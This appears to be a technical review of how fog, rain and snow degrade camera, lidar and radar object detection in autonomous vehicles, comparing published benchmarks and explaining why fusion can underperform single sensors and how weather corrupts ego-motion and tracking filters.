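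Two detectors can still be compared fairly on the same foggy scenes. In real fog, simply adding radar data to the lidar detector lowered its score from 25.82 to 24.52. In the simulation, adding radar to a lidar detector had raised the sparse-traffic score in fog from 36.00 to 63.07. The two tests used different detectors, and the real fog may have been thinner. But real radar data are noisier than simulated data, and the real test showed no sign of such a large benefit.

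### A camera model that failed in fog

Hamilton and Heckman (2026), in *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar*, report the most extreme camera result. They trained a vision-language model, which normally turns images into text, to list the nearby objects in scenes from the K-Radar dataset, with each object's class, distance and direction. One version used the camera and the others used 4D radar. They compared the listed classes with the labelled objects and calculated F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1.

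The camera version scored 0.04 on a foggy recording and 0.07 in light snow. In both, more than 90% of the objects it listed belonged to classes that were not in the scene. Two radar versions scored above 0.44 in all conditions.

Fog may not be the main cause of this failure. Each kind of bad weather is represented by a single recording from one route. The foggy recording shows a mountain road in daylight, while 57% of the training frames came from night drives and only one of the twelve training recordings came from a mountain road. The training set was also small, with about 7,500 frames. The radar versions had a training stage that the camera version lacked, and Hamilton and Heckman themselves say the camera baseline is not a controlled comparison between sensors.

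The camera version's overall F1 also suggests that unfamiliar scenes were a large part of the problem. It was 0.336 across the test recordings, so the camera version must have done far better outside the fog and light snow. The test set included heavy snow on a highway at night, which was also in the training set.

F1 in this study isn't comparable with AP because it doesn't measure whether the objects are located correctly. A description that correctly lists two sedans gets a perfect score even if both distances are wrong.

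### Measured fog and rain in a test hall

Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025) controlled the conditions much more tightly in *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*. They worked in an indoor hall at the Ingolstadt centre where the earlier test with a white SUV took place. They placed a pedestrian dummy, a car and a ball 5 to 50 m from a parked vehicle with cameras and lidars, and recorded them in dry air and in five rates of rain, from 20 to 100 mm per hour. For fog, they filled the hall until visibility was about 8 m, then let the fog thin until visibility reached 100 m.

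The team then ran two camera detectors, YOLO11x and DETR, which other researchers had trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. Instead of AP, the team reported each detector's confidence score for the pedestrian, and ignored detections that scored below 0.5.

| Condition | Distance | YOLO11x | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
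| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | not detected | 0.83 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | not detected | 0.87 |
| Fog, visibility 100 m | 20 m | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 30 m | 10 m | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 10 m | 10 m | 0.83 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the dummy was 10 m away in fog with 10 m visibility, so by the definition of visibility it should have kept about 5% of its contrast. Both detectors still found it with high confidence. The true contrast may have been somewhat higher, because visibility readings in the hall fluctuated as the fog drifted. Even so, a camera detector can apparently recognize a nearby person from a very faint image.

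The choice of detector mattered as much as the rain. In rain of 100 mm per hour, DETR found the dummy at 40 m and YOLO11x missed it in the same images. The researchers suggest that DETR benefits from its attention mechanism, which relates all parts of an image to one another. However, rain that heavy is very rare on real roads. Confidence scores for a single dummy also don't show how often either detector would miss other pedestrians or report objects that aren't there. The team also recorded lidar data but did not evaluate a lidar detector.

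### A camera detector in simulated fog

Panwar and colleagues trained a camera detector, YOLOv8-m, on clear images and then tested it on its own in their simulated scenes, both in clear air and at each fog density. Here mAP runs from 0 to 1.

| Visibility | Trained on clear images | Trained on fog of the same density |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.692 | – |
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.716 |
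| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.647 |

In the thickest fog, the accuracy score of the detector trained in clear weather fell from 0.692 to 0.272. Most of the loss came from missed vehicles. Recall fell from 0.623 to 0.253, while precision fell only from 0.808 to 0.689.

The right-hand column shows that most of these vehicles were still detectable. A detector of the same design, trained on fog of that density, scored 0.647 in the same fog. By this measure, nearly 90% of the loss came from clear-weather training and about 10% from information that the fog destroyed. That split probably overstates the benefit of fog training, since the simulated fog follows one fixed formula and real fog varies much more. At 100 m visibility, the fog-trained detector beat the clear-weather score, which Panwar and colleagues attribute to fog hiding distracting background detail.

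Even a detector trained on foggy images can lose most of its accuracy in thick fog. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a drone detector trained on a mixture of clear and foggy images scored 0.515 in clear conditions and 0.093 in the thickest fog tested. Drones are much smaller targets than cars.

### Why the camera results conflict

Bijelic and colleagues' camera detector gained 2 points in real dense fog. Panwar and colleagues' detector lost a third of its score at 100 m visibility and more at 50 m. Both were trained on clear-weather driving images. Fog density can't explain the different results, because the "dense fog" category in the real data covers only visibility below 100 m.

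The labels explain some of it. Bijelic and colleagues' annotators started from lidar and radar points, then added cars they could see in the images. A car that fog hid from all the sensors got no label, so detectors weren't penalized for missing it. The annotators also skipped objects less than 30 pixels high, but a car in these images shrinks to that size only at about 130 m. In dense fog, then, whether a distant car counted depended mostly on whether it was visible.

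The simulator, by contrast, records the position of every vehicle, so Panwar and colleagues could label vehicles up to 100 m away even when visibility was 50 m. At that visibility, only 0.25% of contrast survives at 100 m. Labelling these hard-to-see vehicles can account for only a small part of the camera's loss, because the fog-trained detector was scored on the same labels and fell just 0.045 below the clear-weather result.

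Easier scenes probably helped the real camera detector more. In dense fog, its AP rose 7 points on hard cars, from 67.79 to 74.96, and 2 points on easy cars. Hard cars include those largely hidden behind other objects, so lighter traffic would help most with them.

The detectors may also have differed in how closely their clear-weather training images resembled fog. When Bijelic and colleagues added simulated fog to the training data of their camera detector, its score on easy cars in dense fog rose by less than a point. Fog training evidently helped this detector little, unlike the one in the simulation. Its clear-weather training images came from real drives by day and night and may have included enough dull, low-contrast scenes to prepare it for fog. But half of the simulated scenes were also at night, so variety in lighting can't fully explain the difference.

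The most likely explanation is that camera detectors can still detect nearby objects that are faintly visible if their training images were varied enough, but fail on distant objects and on scenes unlike their training data. This fits the Ingolstadt result and the failure of Hamilton and Heckman's camera model after training on a few thousand frames. A decisive test would need real fog, repeated scenes, object positions measured without the cameras, and enough vehicles to calculate AP at each distance. The MuFoRa recordings have all of these except enough vehicles.

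### Losses with several causes

*Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger drop for detectors trained on KITTI and tested on 442 real fog samples from Bijelic and colleagues' dataset. On moderately difficult cars, the lidar-camera detector Focals Conv-F scored 85.88 on KITTI and 4.25 in the fog. The lidar detector PointPillars fell from 78.41 to 23.94.

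He and colleagues conclude that simple fusion methods fail in real fog. That may be true, but the fog samples also came from a different vehicle with different cameras and lidars, driven during northern European winters. The team reports no scores for clear-weather samples from the same dataset, so the share of the drop caused by fog is unknown and could be much smaller than the whole. In the cooperative-driving simulation, a change of scenarios alone, in clear air, lowered the score by 16 points.

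Detectors trained on mixed weather lose far less accuracy. In the K-Radar experiments in *RAF*, adding lidar to a camera-radar detector called CRN raised its AP in bad weather from 41.5 to 66.4, so lidar was still very useful in those conditions. Adding a camera to lidar-radar detectors sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. But an average over all of K-Radar's bad weather can hide a severe loss in the thickest fog.

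### Which losses deserve the word "collapse"

Researchers use "collapse" for anything from a moderate drop to near-total failure. A reasonable standard for collapse is a detector losing at least half of its clear-weather score in a test where mainly the weather changed.

| Study and detector | Weather | Share of clear score lost | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bijelic and colleagues, lidar only | real dense fog | 61% | vehicle, sensors |
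| Bijelic and colleagues, AVOD-FPN | real dense fog | 49% | vehicle, sensors |
| Bijelic and colleagues, Fusion SSD | real dense fog | 16% | vehicle, sensors |
| Bijelic and colleagues, lidar only | real snow or rain | 8% | vehicle, sensors |
| Yazgan and colleagues, lidar-camera, sparse traffic | simulated fog | 51% | scenes, sensors, labels |
| Yazgan and colleagues, lidar-camera, sparse traffic | simulated heavy rain | 3% | scenes, sensors, labels |
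| Panwar and colleagues, camera only | simulated fog, 50 m visibility | 61% | scenes, sensors, labels |
| He and colleagues, Focals Conv-F | real fog | 95% | only the detector |

Lidar detectors trained in clear weather collapse in dense fog, both in simulation and on real roads, even though the real fog scenes were easier. Fusion detectors that depend heavily on lidar also collapse. AVOD-FPN lost just under half its score, and would probably have lost more than half if the foggy roads had been as busy as the clear ones. Fusion SSD did not collapse, since it kept 84% of its score, but the loss was serious because it left the detector less accurate than a camera alone.

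The camera detector in simulated fog also meets the standard for a collapse. A collapse in real fog is unproven, because Hamilton and Heckman's result comes from one recording and Bijelic and colleagues found no loss. None of the rain or snow results in the table comes close to that standard.

Even the collapse in lidar accuracy depends partly on training. Panwar and colleagues trained a lidar detector only on light fog, with 165 m visibility. When they tested it at 50 m visibility, its mAP fell from 0.913 to 0.755, a loss of just 17%. But they tested it only within about 40 m of the vehicle. In the denser fog, the simulated lidar returned almost nothing beyond roughly 36 m, so further training would not have helped the detector find more distant vehicles.

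## Why can fusion do worse than a single sensor?

Fusion improves on a single sensor only if the weight given to each sensor matches its current accuracy. A network trained in clear weather learns weights that suit clear weather. In fog, those weights can make the fused result worse than the result from the camera alone.

Suppose a lidar and a camera each estimate the distance to a car, with independent errors that average out to zero. In clear air, the error variance (the average squared error) is 1 m² for the lidar and 4 m² for the camera. If the lidar gets weight $w$ and the camera $1-w$, the variance of the fused estimate is

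$$\sigma^2 = w^2\,\sigma_{\text{lidar}}^2 + (1-w)^2\,\sigma_{\text{camera}}^2$$

The best weights are proportional to one over each variance, which gives 0.8 for the lidar and 0.2 for the camera. The fused variance is then 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than the lidar's variance of 1 and the camera's variance of 4.

Now fog raises the lidar's variance to 25 and leaves the camera's at 4:

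| | Lidar | Camera | Fused, clear-air weights | Fused, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fog | 25 | 4 | 16.16 | 3.45 |

With the old weights, the typical error is about 4 m, twice the camera's. With the correct weights for fog, about 0.14 for the lidar and 0.86 for the camera, fusion is slightly more accurate than the camera alone. With the old weights, fusion is already worse than the camera alone once the lidar's variance exceeds 6.

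In fog, false lidar returns come mostly from droplets near the sensor, so the errors don't average out to zero. If the lidar places the car 10 m too close and the camera is right, averaging them with the old weights places it 8 m too close. A missing measurement can be just as harmful. If the lidar returns nothing and the software enters a zero, a car 50 m away appears to be at 10 m. Fusion networks are much more complicated than a weighted average, but their parameters are also fixed after training, and many networks represent missing lidar data as zeros.

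### How a network comes to depend on lidar

Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the training data. If the camera and lidar nearly always agree in those data, relying on the lidar almost never causes an error, so training doesn't correct this reliance. Bijelic and colleagues blame the poor results of several of their fusion detectors in dense fog on the networks having learned to treat the sensors as redundant. In such fog, the lidar may miss an object that the camera can see.

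Many researchers also point to *modality dominance*, in which a network relies on the sensor that is easiest to learn from and neglects the rest. For 3D boxes, that sensor is usually lidar, because it measures positions directly while an image network has to learn to estimate depth. Once the network can predict most of the labels from lidar features, little training error is left to improve the camera features. *CCF* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in detectors that generate separate object candidates from each sensor. These detectors underused the camera candidates at several stages, including training and the final fusion.

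The best balance between sensors also varies from object to object, even in ordinary driving data. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) recorded which sensors detected each of about 400,000 labelled objects in nuScenes, KITTI and Waymo. The camera was the only sensor to detect 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks. Camera-only detections were most common 10 to 30 m away, where designers usually expect lidar to do better. A network that neglects its camera would therefore miss some kinds of object much more often than others.

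AVOD, one of the lidar-camera detectors that Bijelic and colleagues tested, has a clear-weather assumption built into its design. It starts with many candidate boxes, and its training favours those that contain lidar points. This saves computation in clear air, where a box without points rarely contains a car. In dense fog, a real car may return no points, while droplets near the sensor can put points in boxes that contain no car. This could explain why AVOD scored low in dense fog and why Frustum PointNet, which searches the image first, did much better. But the two detectors differ in other ways, and Bijelic and colleagues did not retrain AVOD without the rule that favours boxes with points.

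### Degrading one sensor at a time

Three teams have tested the fusion detector BEVFusion on the nuScenes dataset by damaging or removing the data from one sensor and leaving the other clean. BEVFusion extracts camera and lidar features separately, stacks them in a bird's-eye-view grid and passes them through shared layers.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) blurred parts of the camera images to imitate a fogged lens, or deleted lidar points at random, without retraining the detector. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, and Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, removed each sensor completely. The table gives mAP for the fused detector and for the better of two single-sensor detectors.

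| Camera data | Lidar data | Fused | Better single-sensor detector | Source of fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 68.5 | 64.7 (lidar) | Kumar and colleagues |
| partly blurred | clean | 65.7 | 64.7 (lidar) | Kumar and colleagues |
| none | clean | 56.4 | 64.7 (lidar) | Essl and colleagues |
| clean | 90% of points removed | 50.1 | 35.6 (camera) | Kumar and colleagues |
| clean | none | 0.0 | 35.6 (camera) | Zhang, Wang and Zuo |

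The single-sensor scores all come from the Limerick study. The teams' versions of BEVFusion have clean scores from 66.9 to 68.5, a difference too small to affect the pattern.

Fusion did worse than a single sensor only when one sensor was missing entirely. Without a camera, the fused detector scored about 8 points less than a lidar-only detector. Without lidar, it detected essentially nothing, even though its cameras worked perfectly and a camera-only detector scored 35.6.

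Partial damage had the opposite effect. As Kumar and colleagues removed more lidar points, the benefit of fusion increased. The fused detector scored 4 points higher than the lidar-only detector on clean data, 7 higher with 60% of the lidar points removed and 16 higher with 90% removed, when the lidar-only detector scored 34.1.

Apparently the camera helped the fused detector find objects, and the few remaining lidar points helped it locate them accurately. By the NDS formula, the average quality of matched boxes is twice the NDS minus the mAP, which gives 65.8 for the fused detector with 90% of its lidar points removed but only 46.8 for the camera-only detector.

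Removing the first 90% of the lidar points therefore lowered mAP by 18 points, and removing the last 10% lowered it by another 50. The first drop was probably smaller because random deletion leaves at least a few points on most objects. BEVFusion also normally combines ten successive lidar scans, so a tenth of the points is about as many as one full scan contains.

Other tests by Zhang, Wang and Zuo support this explanation. When they kept lidar data for only a third of the full circle around the car, BEVFusion's score fell from a clean 66.9 to 20.2, a little under a third. When they removed the lidar returns from about half of the objects, it fell to 34.3, about half. The cameras still covered everything in both tests. BEVFusion seems to need at least some lidar data wherever it reports an object.

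Fog removes nearly all the lidar points from distant objects but leaves many on nearby ones, so a test that deletes the same share of points everywhere probably makes fusion look more robust in fog than it is.

### What the other Limerick studies add

The Limerick group also tested a network that marks each square of a BEV grid as containing a vehicle or not. The score is the IoU between the marked area and the area vehicles actually occupy. Kumar, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion*, blurred the camera images in patches copied from real dirty lenses and left the other sensors clean.

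| Sensors | Clean | Blurred camera | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 47.4 | 34.3 | 13.1 | 28% |
| Camera and radar | 55.7 | 43.1 | 12.6 | 23% |
| Camera and lidar | 60.8 | 50.3 | 10.5 | 17% |
| All three | 64.5 | 54.5 | 10.0 | 16% |

The team is right that extra sensors reduce the damage, but the percentages exaggerate the effect. The three-sensor version starts from a higher score, so a 13.1-point loss would be only 20% of that score. Measured in points, the loss shrank by just 3. The study also didn't test a lidar-only or radar-only version, so it can't show whether fusion with the blurred camera did worse than leaving the camera out.

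*Exploring Sensor Impact and Architectural Robustness in Adverse Weather on BEV Perception* (2025), from the same group, extends the tests to radar and lidar and compares several network designs. With blurred or dirty cameras, BEVCar scored 45.6% IoU on vehicles and a network called CVT scored 36.0%. The study credits BEVCar's attention-based transformer design. But CVT is also a transformer, and it uses only cameras, while BEVCar also uses radar, so the design alone can't explain the gap.

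The study also found signs that *backward projection* is more robust than *forward projection*. Forward projection, the usual method, places camera features by their estimated depth. Backward projection starts from each grid square and looks up the part of the image that should show it, so it depends less on a single depth estimate.

*Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) imitates heavy rain and fog by shifting radar points at random, with a standard deviation of up to 2 m. Real fog hardly affects radar, so a network that fails this test might still work well in fog.

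### Missing data and misleading data

A sensor that sends plausible but wrong data is harder to detect than one that sends no data. Zhang, Wang and Zuo tested this case with simulated snow, which altered the camera images, deleted some lidar points, shifted others and added false ones. The table compares the fused detector BEVFusion with two single-sensor detectors, DETR3D (cameras) and CenterPoint (lidar).

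| Snow severity | Camera only | Lidar only | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | 54.7 | 59.4 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 43.1 | 48.8 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Fusion helped in light snow but hurt in heavy snow. At severity 4, all seven standard fusion detectors tested scored between 6.4 and 7.6, well below the lidar-only detector's 11.9. This time the camera was the worse sensor, so the problem isn't only that networks rely too much on lidar.

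A useless camera doesn't always do this much harm. In the darkest simulated night, the camera-only detector scored 2.0, but BEVFusion scored 62.1, better than lidar alone at 56.3. One possible reason is that BEVFusion trained on nuScenes, which includes night drives but no snow. But unlike the night test, the snow test also changed the lidar data.

In the thickest simulated fog, BEVFusion again beat both single sensors, scoring 50.0 against 34.7 for lidar alone and 17.1 for the camera alone. The simulated fog removed distant lidar points and dimmed the rest but, unlike real fog, added no false returns near the sensor. The contrast with snow suggests that false points are especially harmful to fusion. Confirming this would require adding and removing the false points while keeping the rest of the simulation the same.

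Essl and colleagues report that BEVFusion's NDS was 70.3 on clean data, 53.6 with no camera and 34.5 in the most severe version of a test labelled "camera fog". If that test left the lidar data clean, as the label suggests, BEVFusion did much worse with a foggy camera than with no camera. But the paper doesn't specify whether the lidar data was also fogged, which could account for the same drop.

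Bad sensor data can make a fusion system miss real objects or report false ones. For example, suppose a late-fusion system multiplies the likelihood ratios from its camera and lidar. In fog, the camera finds a pedestrian with a ratio of 8, while the lidar's confidence is very low. In clear air, such low confidence would be strong evidence that no one is there, so a system trained in clear weather might give the lidar a ratio of 0.05. The product is 0.4, and if the prior odds are even, the system rejects a pedestrian the camera had found. The lidar's ratio should have been close to 1, because low lidar confidence in fog is weak evidence either way.

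The reverse error occurs if a cluster of false returns resembles a person. A lidar ratio of 40 would then override a camera ratio of 0.2, because their product is 8. The car might brake hard when no one is there.

It isn't clear how often each error occurs in practice. In the example images from the BEVFusion occlusion study, the detector mostly missed objects, but the study deleted points, which is unlikely to create false objects. The snow test added false points, but mAP doesn't show whether the fused detectors mistook them for objects.

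### Which causes have experiments isolated?

The best evidence comes from tests with the lidar removed. Zhang, Wang and Zuo trained several copies of a modified BEVFusion that differed only in how often each sensor was missing. Every copy had both sensors in half of its training samples. One copy had only lidar in the other half, and it scored 5.2 when tested without lidar. Another trained without lidar in a quarter of the samples and without cameras in another quarter, and it scored 32.8 on the same test. On clean data, the two copies scored almost the same, 67.8 and 68.3. So a network that always has lidar in training can fail almost completely without it, even if its design would allow it to work with cameras alone.

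Training data are only part of the explanation, though. When the team trained the standard BEVFusion with the same mixture of missing sensors, it scored only 12.1 without lidar, and its clean score fell to 56.1.

A second experiment traced part of the problem to how the detector places camera features in the BEV grid. The modified detector can place them using lidar measurements or the images alone. The team removed the lidar data and tested the trained detector with each method, without changing its parameters. It scored 0.0 with the lidar-guided method and 31.6 with the image-based one. The camera data were still usable, but the lidar-guided method could not place their features correctly without lidar.

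Lidar-guided placement can't be the only cause. A second detector, also named BEVFusion, processes its camera data independently of the lidar. *BEVFusion* (2022), the paper that introduced it, reported that fusion scored 15.5 points more than lidar alone when objects returned no lidar points. Yet in Zhang, Wang and Zuo's tests, the detector's score fell to 0.0 when all the lidar data were missing. Its dependence on lidar must arise later, where the features are combined or turned into boxes.

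Essl and colleagues found evidence of the same thing in the first BEVFusion. They froze the parts that extract features from raw data, changed how the detector combines those features, and retrained the later layers with both sensors and with each one alone. With only camera data, the score rose from 1.1 to 20.0. The camera features evidently already contained useful information that the later layers had not learned to use without lidar. The score was still well below the 35.6 of a camera-only detector, which may be because modality dominance left the camera features underdeveloped or because three rounds of retraining were too few.

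The idea that lidar holds back the camera's learning is still largely conjecture. Zhang, Wang and Zuo found that skipping the initial camera-only training cut the score without lidar from 32.8 to 2.1. Modality dominance would predict that drop, but the score on clean data also fell, from 68.3 to 23.4, so the whole network may have been undertrained.

It is also uncertain how far these findings explain failures in real fog. The clearest experiments remove the lidar data completely, whereas fog leaves some correct points and adds false ones. Fixed reliance on lidar is still the most plausible explanation for the losses Bijelic and colleagues measured, but they did not run such experiments on real fog data.

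### Is late fusion safer?

Late fusion has a clear advantage when a sensor fails completely, because losing the lidar doesn't affect the camera's separate detector. The system only has to detect that the lidar is missing and set the lidar's likelihood ratio to 1. BEVFusion has no such fallback unless its designers build and train one.

Late fusion with fixed weights also did well in simulated fog. Venkatachalam and colleagues calibrated the fusion rule only on clear data, then measured AP for pedestrians on KITTI images and lidar data with added fog.

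| Visibility | Camera | Lidar | Fixed late fusion | Lead over better sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 75 m | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 50 m | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 30 m | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

Fusion outperformed each sensor alone throughout, but its lead shrank by more than half and might disappear in thicker fog. The rule also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, which is less true in fog because a distant pedestrian is hard for both sensors to detect.

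The study doesn't compare late fusion with early or intermediate fusion. The closest evidence comes from Bijelic and colleagues' tests, in which Fusion SSD, an intermediate-fusion design, lost more accuracy in dense fog than Concat SSD, an early-fusion one.

The team's most tightly connected network, which exchanged features between the sensors at many layers, did better than both. Even without the team's special weighting, its score fell only from 90.07 to 86.77. This is hard to reconcile with the view that tight coupling makes fusion brittle. However, training may explain part of the result. The team describes randomly removing sensors when training its own design, and the simpler networks may not have been trained that way.

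In late fusion, weak evidence from different sensors can't be combined early enough to help. A pedestrian in fog may produce three lidar points and a faint outline in the image. Together these might be enough to detect the pedestrian, but each detector could reject its own part before fusion begins. Venkatachalam and colleagues reduce this risk by running their detectors at very high sensitivity, so that weak candidates reach the fusion step. Even then, that step receives only a box and a confidence score from each detector, not the points or the outline.

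The BEVFusion occlusion study tested detection with 90% of the lidar points removed. Separate camera and lidar detectors scored 35.6 and 34.1, while the network that combined their features scored 50.1. Kumar and colleagues did not test a late-fusion system built from those two detectors, but it would need to score almost 15 points higher than the better one to match the network.

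## Why do motion and sensing become unpredictable together?

Rain and snow degrade a vehicle's sensors and make the road slippery, so two kinds of volatility often rise together. *Sensing volatility* is change over time in how noisy, sparse or biased the measurements are. *Dynamics volatility* is change over time in how predictably the vehicle and other road users move. Software that adjusts for only one can do worse than software that adjusts for neither.

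Rapidly changing conditions are harder to handle than steadily bad ones. Engineers could tune a system for the poor lidar data that steady fog produces, but the right settings keep changing in patchy fog or during three seconds of spray from a passing lorry. Likewise, a controller can adapt more easily to a road evenly covered in snow than to dry asphalt with scattered ice.

### Shared causes and some exceptions

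Falling snow hides objects from cameras, adds false lidar returns and settles on the road. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of driving in bad conditions, uses friction coefficients of 0.8 for dry roads, 0.4 for wet ones and 0.2 for snow. The friction coefficient is the largest force the tyres can transmit to the road, divided by the weight they carry. At 0.2, a car can brake or turn only a quarter as hard as at 0.8. Real values also depend on the tyres, the temperature and the depth of the water.

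Weather also changes how other people drive. They may slow down, leave larger gaps, swerve around deep water or drift out of lanes they can't see. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe a "vicious cycle" in which weather disturbs a car's sensors and motion, the car behaves unusually, and nearby drivers react, which changes the scene the sensors have to interpret. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. Some changes in driving could even make traffic easier to predict, since slower cars move less between two scans.

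In track tests, sensing errors have caused erratic driving. USDOT's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) describes tests of five production cars at a closed track in Ohio in 2018 and 2019. The cars used cameras and radar to steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision. In falling rain, some detected the water as an object and braked, sometimes very hard. Others lost track of the vehicle ahead and sped up. They usually corrected the mistake quickly, but a driver behind would still have had to react to the unnecessary braking. Water on the road rarely stopped the cars from detecting lane lines. Newer cars may behave differently.

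Poor sensing and poor grip don't always coincide, as these typical cases show:

| Conditions | Sensing | Grip |
|---|---|---|
| Falling snow | worse, especially lidar | much worse |
| Heavy rain | worse, radar only slightly | worse |
| Thick fog over a dry road | camera and lidar much worse | unchanged |
| Black ice in clear air | almost unchanged | much worse |
| Low sun over a dry road | camera much worse | unchanged |
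| Wet road after rain | slightly worse, from puddles and spray | worse |

Poor grip can also outlast poor visibility. A road stays wet after the rain stops, and snow can lie for weeks under a clear sky. A system needs to estimate grip and visibility separately, because if it guessed one from the other, it would drive more slowly than necessary in fog on a dry road and far too fast on black ice.

### How wheel slip corrupts sensor data

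To use old sensor data correctly, a car needs an estimate of how far it has moved since recording it. On nuScenes, for example, BEVFusion combines ten lidar scans that cover about half a second. Before combining them, the software shifts each old scan to correct for the car's own movement, or *ego-motion*.

A car can measure its ego-motion cheaply from how fast its wheels turn, but only if the tyres don't slip. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s and braking makes its wheels turn 7% too slowly, its measured speed is about 14 m/s. If the wheels lock on ice, the measured speed is zero even though the car is still sliding. If the wheels spin under acceleration, the measured speed is too high.

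A speed error of 1 m/s puts a scan from half a second ago 0.5 m out of place, so a parked car looks smeared. Heading errors shift distant points more than near ones. If the car carrying the sensors skids and the software misjudges its rotation by 1°, old points 50 m away end up 87 cm to one side. On KITTI, a sideways error of 40 cm is enough to make a correct detection count as a miss.

Radar has a further problem. It measures an object's speed relative to the car, so the software has to add the car's own speed to tell whether the object is moving. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* gives the correction as

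$$v_r = v_{\text{rel}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{ego}} \cdot \mathbf{u}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the radar's measurement, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{ego}}$ is the car's velocity and $\mathbf{u}$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from the sensor to the object. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s, but its wheels are spinning and the software takes its speed to be 16 m/s. A parked car straight ahead has a relative speed of −15 m/s, so its corrected speed is 1 m/s instead of 0. If that is above the threshold for motion, the software treats the parked car as moving away. Objects directly to the side are unaffected, because the car's forward speed adds nothing in that direction.

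The same method combines old radar points with new ones. If an old point seems to be moving, the method shifts it along the line of sight by $v_r$ times the elapsed time, so over 0.5 s the parked car's points end up 0.5 m too far away. The software then subtracts the distance the ego vehicle has travelled. If it calculates that distance from the same wrong speed, it subtracts 0.5 m too much, and the two errors cancel for an object straight ahead. If it takes the ego vehicle's position from a better source, such as satellite navigation, the 0.5 m error remains. Correcting ego-motion in only one part of the software can therefore make the combined points less accurate.

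Cars can measure their motion without relying on their wheels. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that combine satellite positioning with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. One of these systems is accurate to 8 mm horizontally. Rain barely weakens the satellite signals, but tunnels can block them. Radar can also measure the car's speed directly, since stationary objects straight ahead approach at exactly that speed. Cars can also track their motion by matching successive lidar scans, but this is less reliable in fog and snow.

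It is hard to tell how much ego-motion errors reduce detection accuracy in real snow. Tests that add simulated snow to recorded drives usually miss this effect, because the recorded motion comes from a car with normal grip.

### A tracking filter that misjudges the cause

After detecting an object, a car has to track it over time. A standard tool for this is the Kalman filter. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) covers it as part of state estimation. The filter predicts the object's position, compares the prediction with a new measurement, and produces an estimate between the two.

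In the simplest case, the filter tracks a single number, such as a cyclist's distance from the kerb. The true value changes at random, with a process variance of $Q$ per step. The sensor adds an error with measurement variance $R$. Because the changes are random, the filter's best prediction is its previous estimate. It then moves that estimate towards the new measurement by a fraction called the *gain*, $K$:

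$$K = \frac{P+Q}{P+Q+R}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = K R$$

Here $P$ is the error variance of the previous estimate, and $P_{\text{new}}$ is the error variance after the new measurement. With $Q = 1$ and $R = 2$, the filter settles at a gain of 0.5 and an error variance of 1.

Dynamics volatility changes $Q$, and sensing volatility changes $R$. Suppose a snowstorm raises both ninefold, to 9 and 18. The best gain is still 0.5, because it depends only on the ratio of $Q$ to $R$. But the true error variance rises to 9, while a filter with the old settings still reports 1. The typical error is three times what the filter reports, so a planner that sets its safety margins from the reported error leaves only a third of the margin it needs.

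Now suppose the car has a monitor that correctly detects the noisier sensor data. The filter raises $R$ to 18 but leaves $Q$ at 1, which lowers the gain to 0.21. It now responds too slowly to a cyclist who is moving less predictably than before. For any fixed gain, the true error variance $V$ settles at

$$V = \frac{(1-K)^2 Q + K^2 R}{1-(1-K)^2}$$

With a gain of 0.21 and the true variances of 9 and 18, this gives 17.1, almost twice the error of the filter that made no adjustment. Allowing only for the less predictable motion also makes things worse:

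| Filter's assumption in the storm | Gain | Reported error variance | True error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 0.50 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Only the sensor is worse | 0.21 | 3.8 | 17.1 |
| Only the motion is less predictable | 0.84 | 1.7 | 13.3 |
| Both have changed | 0.50 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The same sensor monitor could be very useful in fog over a dry road. If $R$ rises to 18 and $Q$ actually stays at 1, lowering the gain to 0.21 cuts the true error variance from 6.3 to 3.8. An adjustment that works in a fog chamber can therefore do harm in a snowstorm.

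The equal ninefold rise is only an example. In real weather, the two variances rarely change by exactly the same factor, so the best gain usually changes somewhat.

### Separating the causes

The filter's prediction errors (the differences between its predictions and the new measurements) contain clues about what has changed. With the original settings, their variance should be $P + Q + R = 4$. A much larger variance means that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause.

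The signs of successive prediction errors help to identify the cause. If the sensor has become noisier, a bad measurement pulls the estimate too far in one direction and the next measurement tends to fall on the other side, so successive errors tend to have opposite signs. If the motion has become less predictable, the estimate lags behind the object, and successive errors tend to have the same sign.

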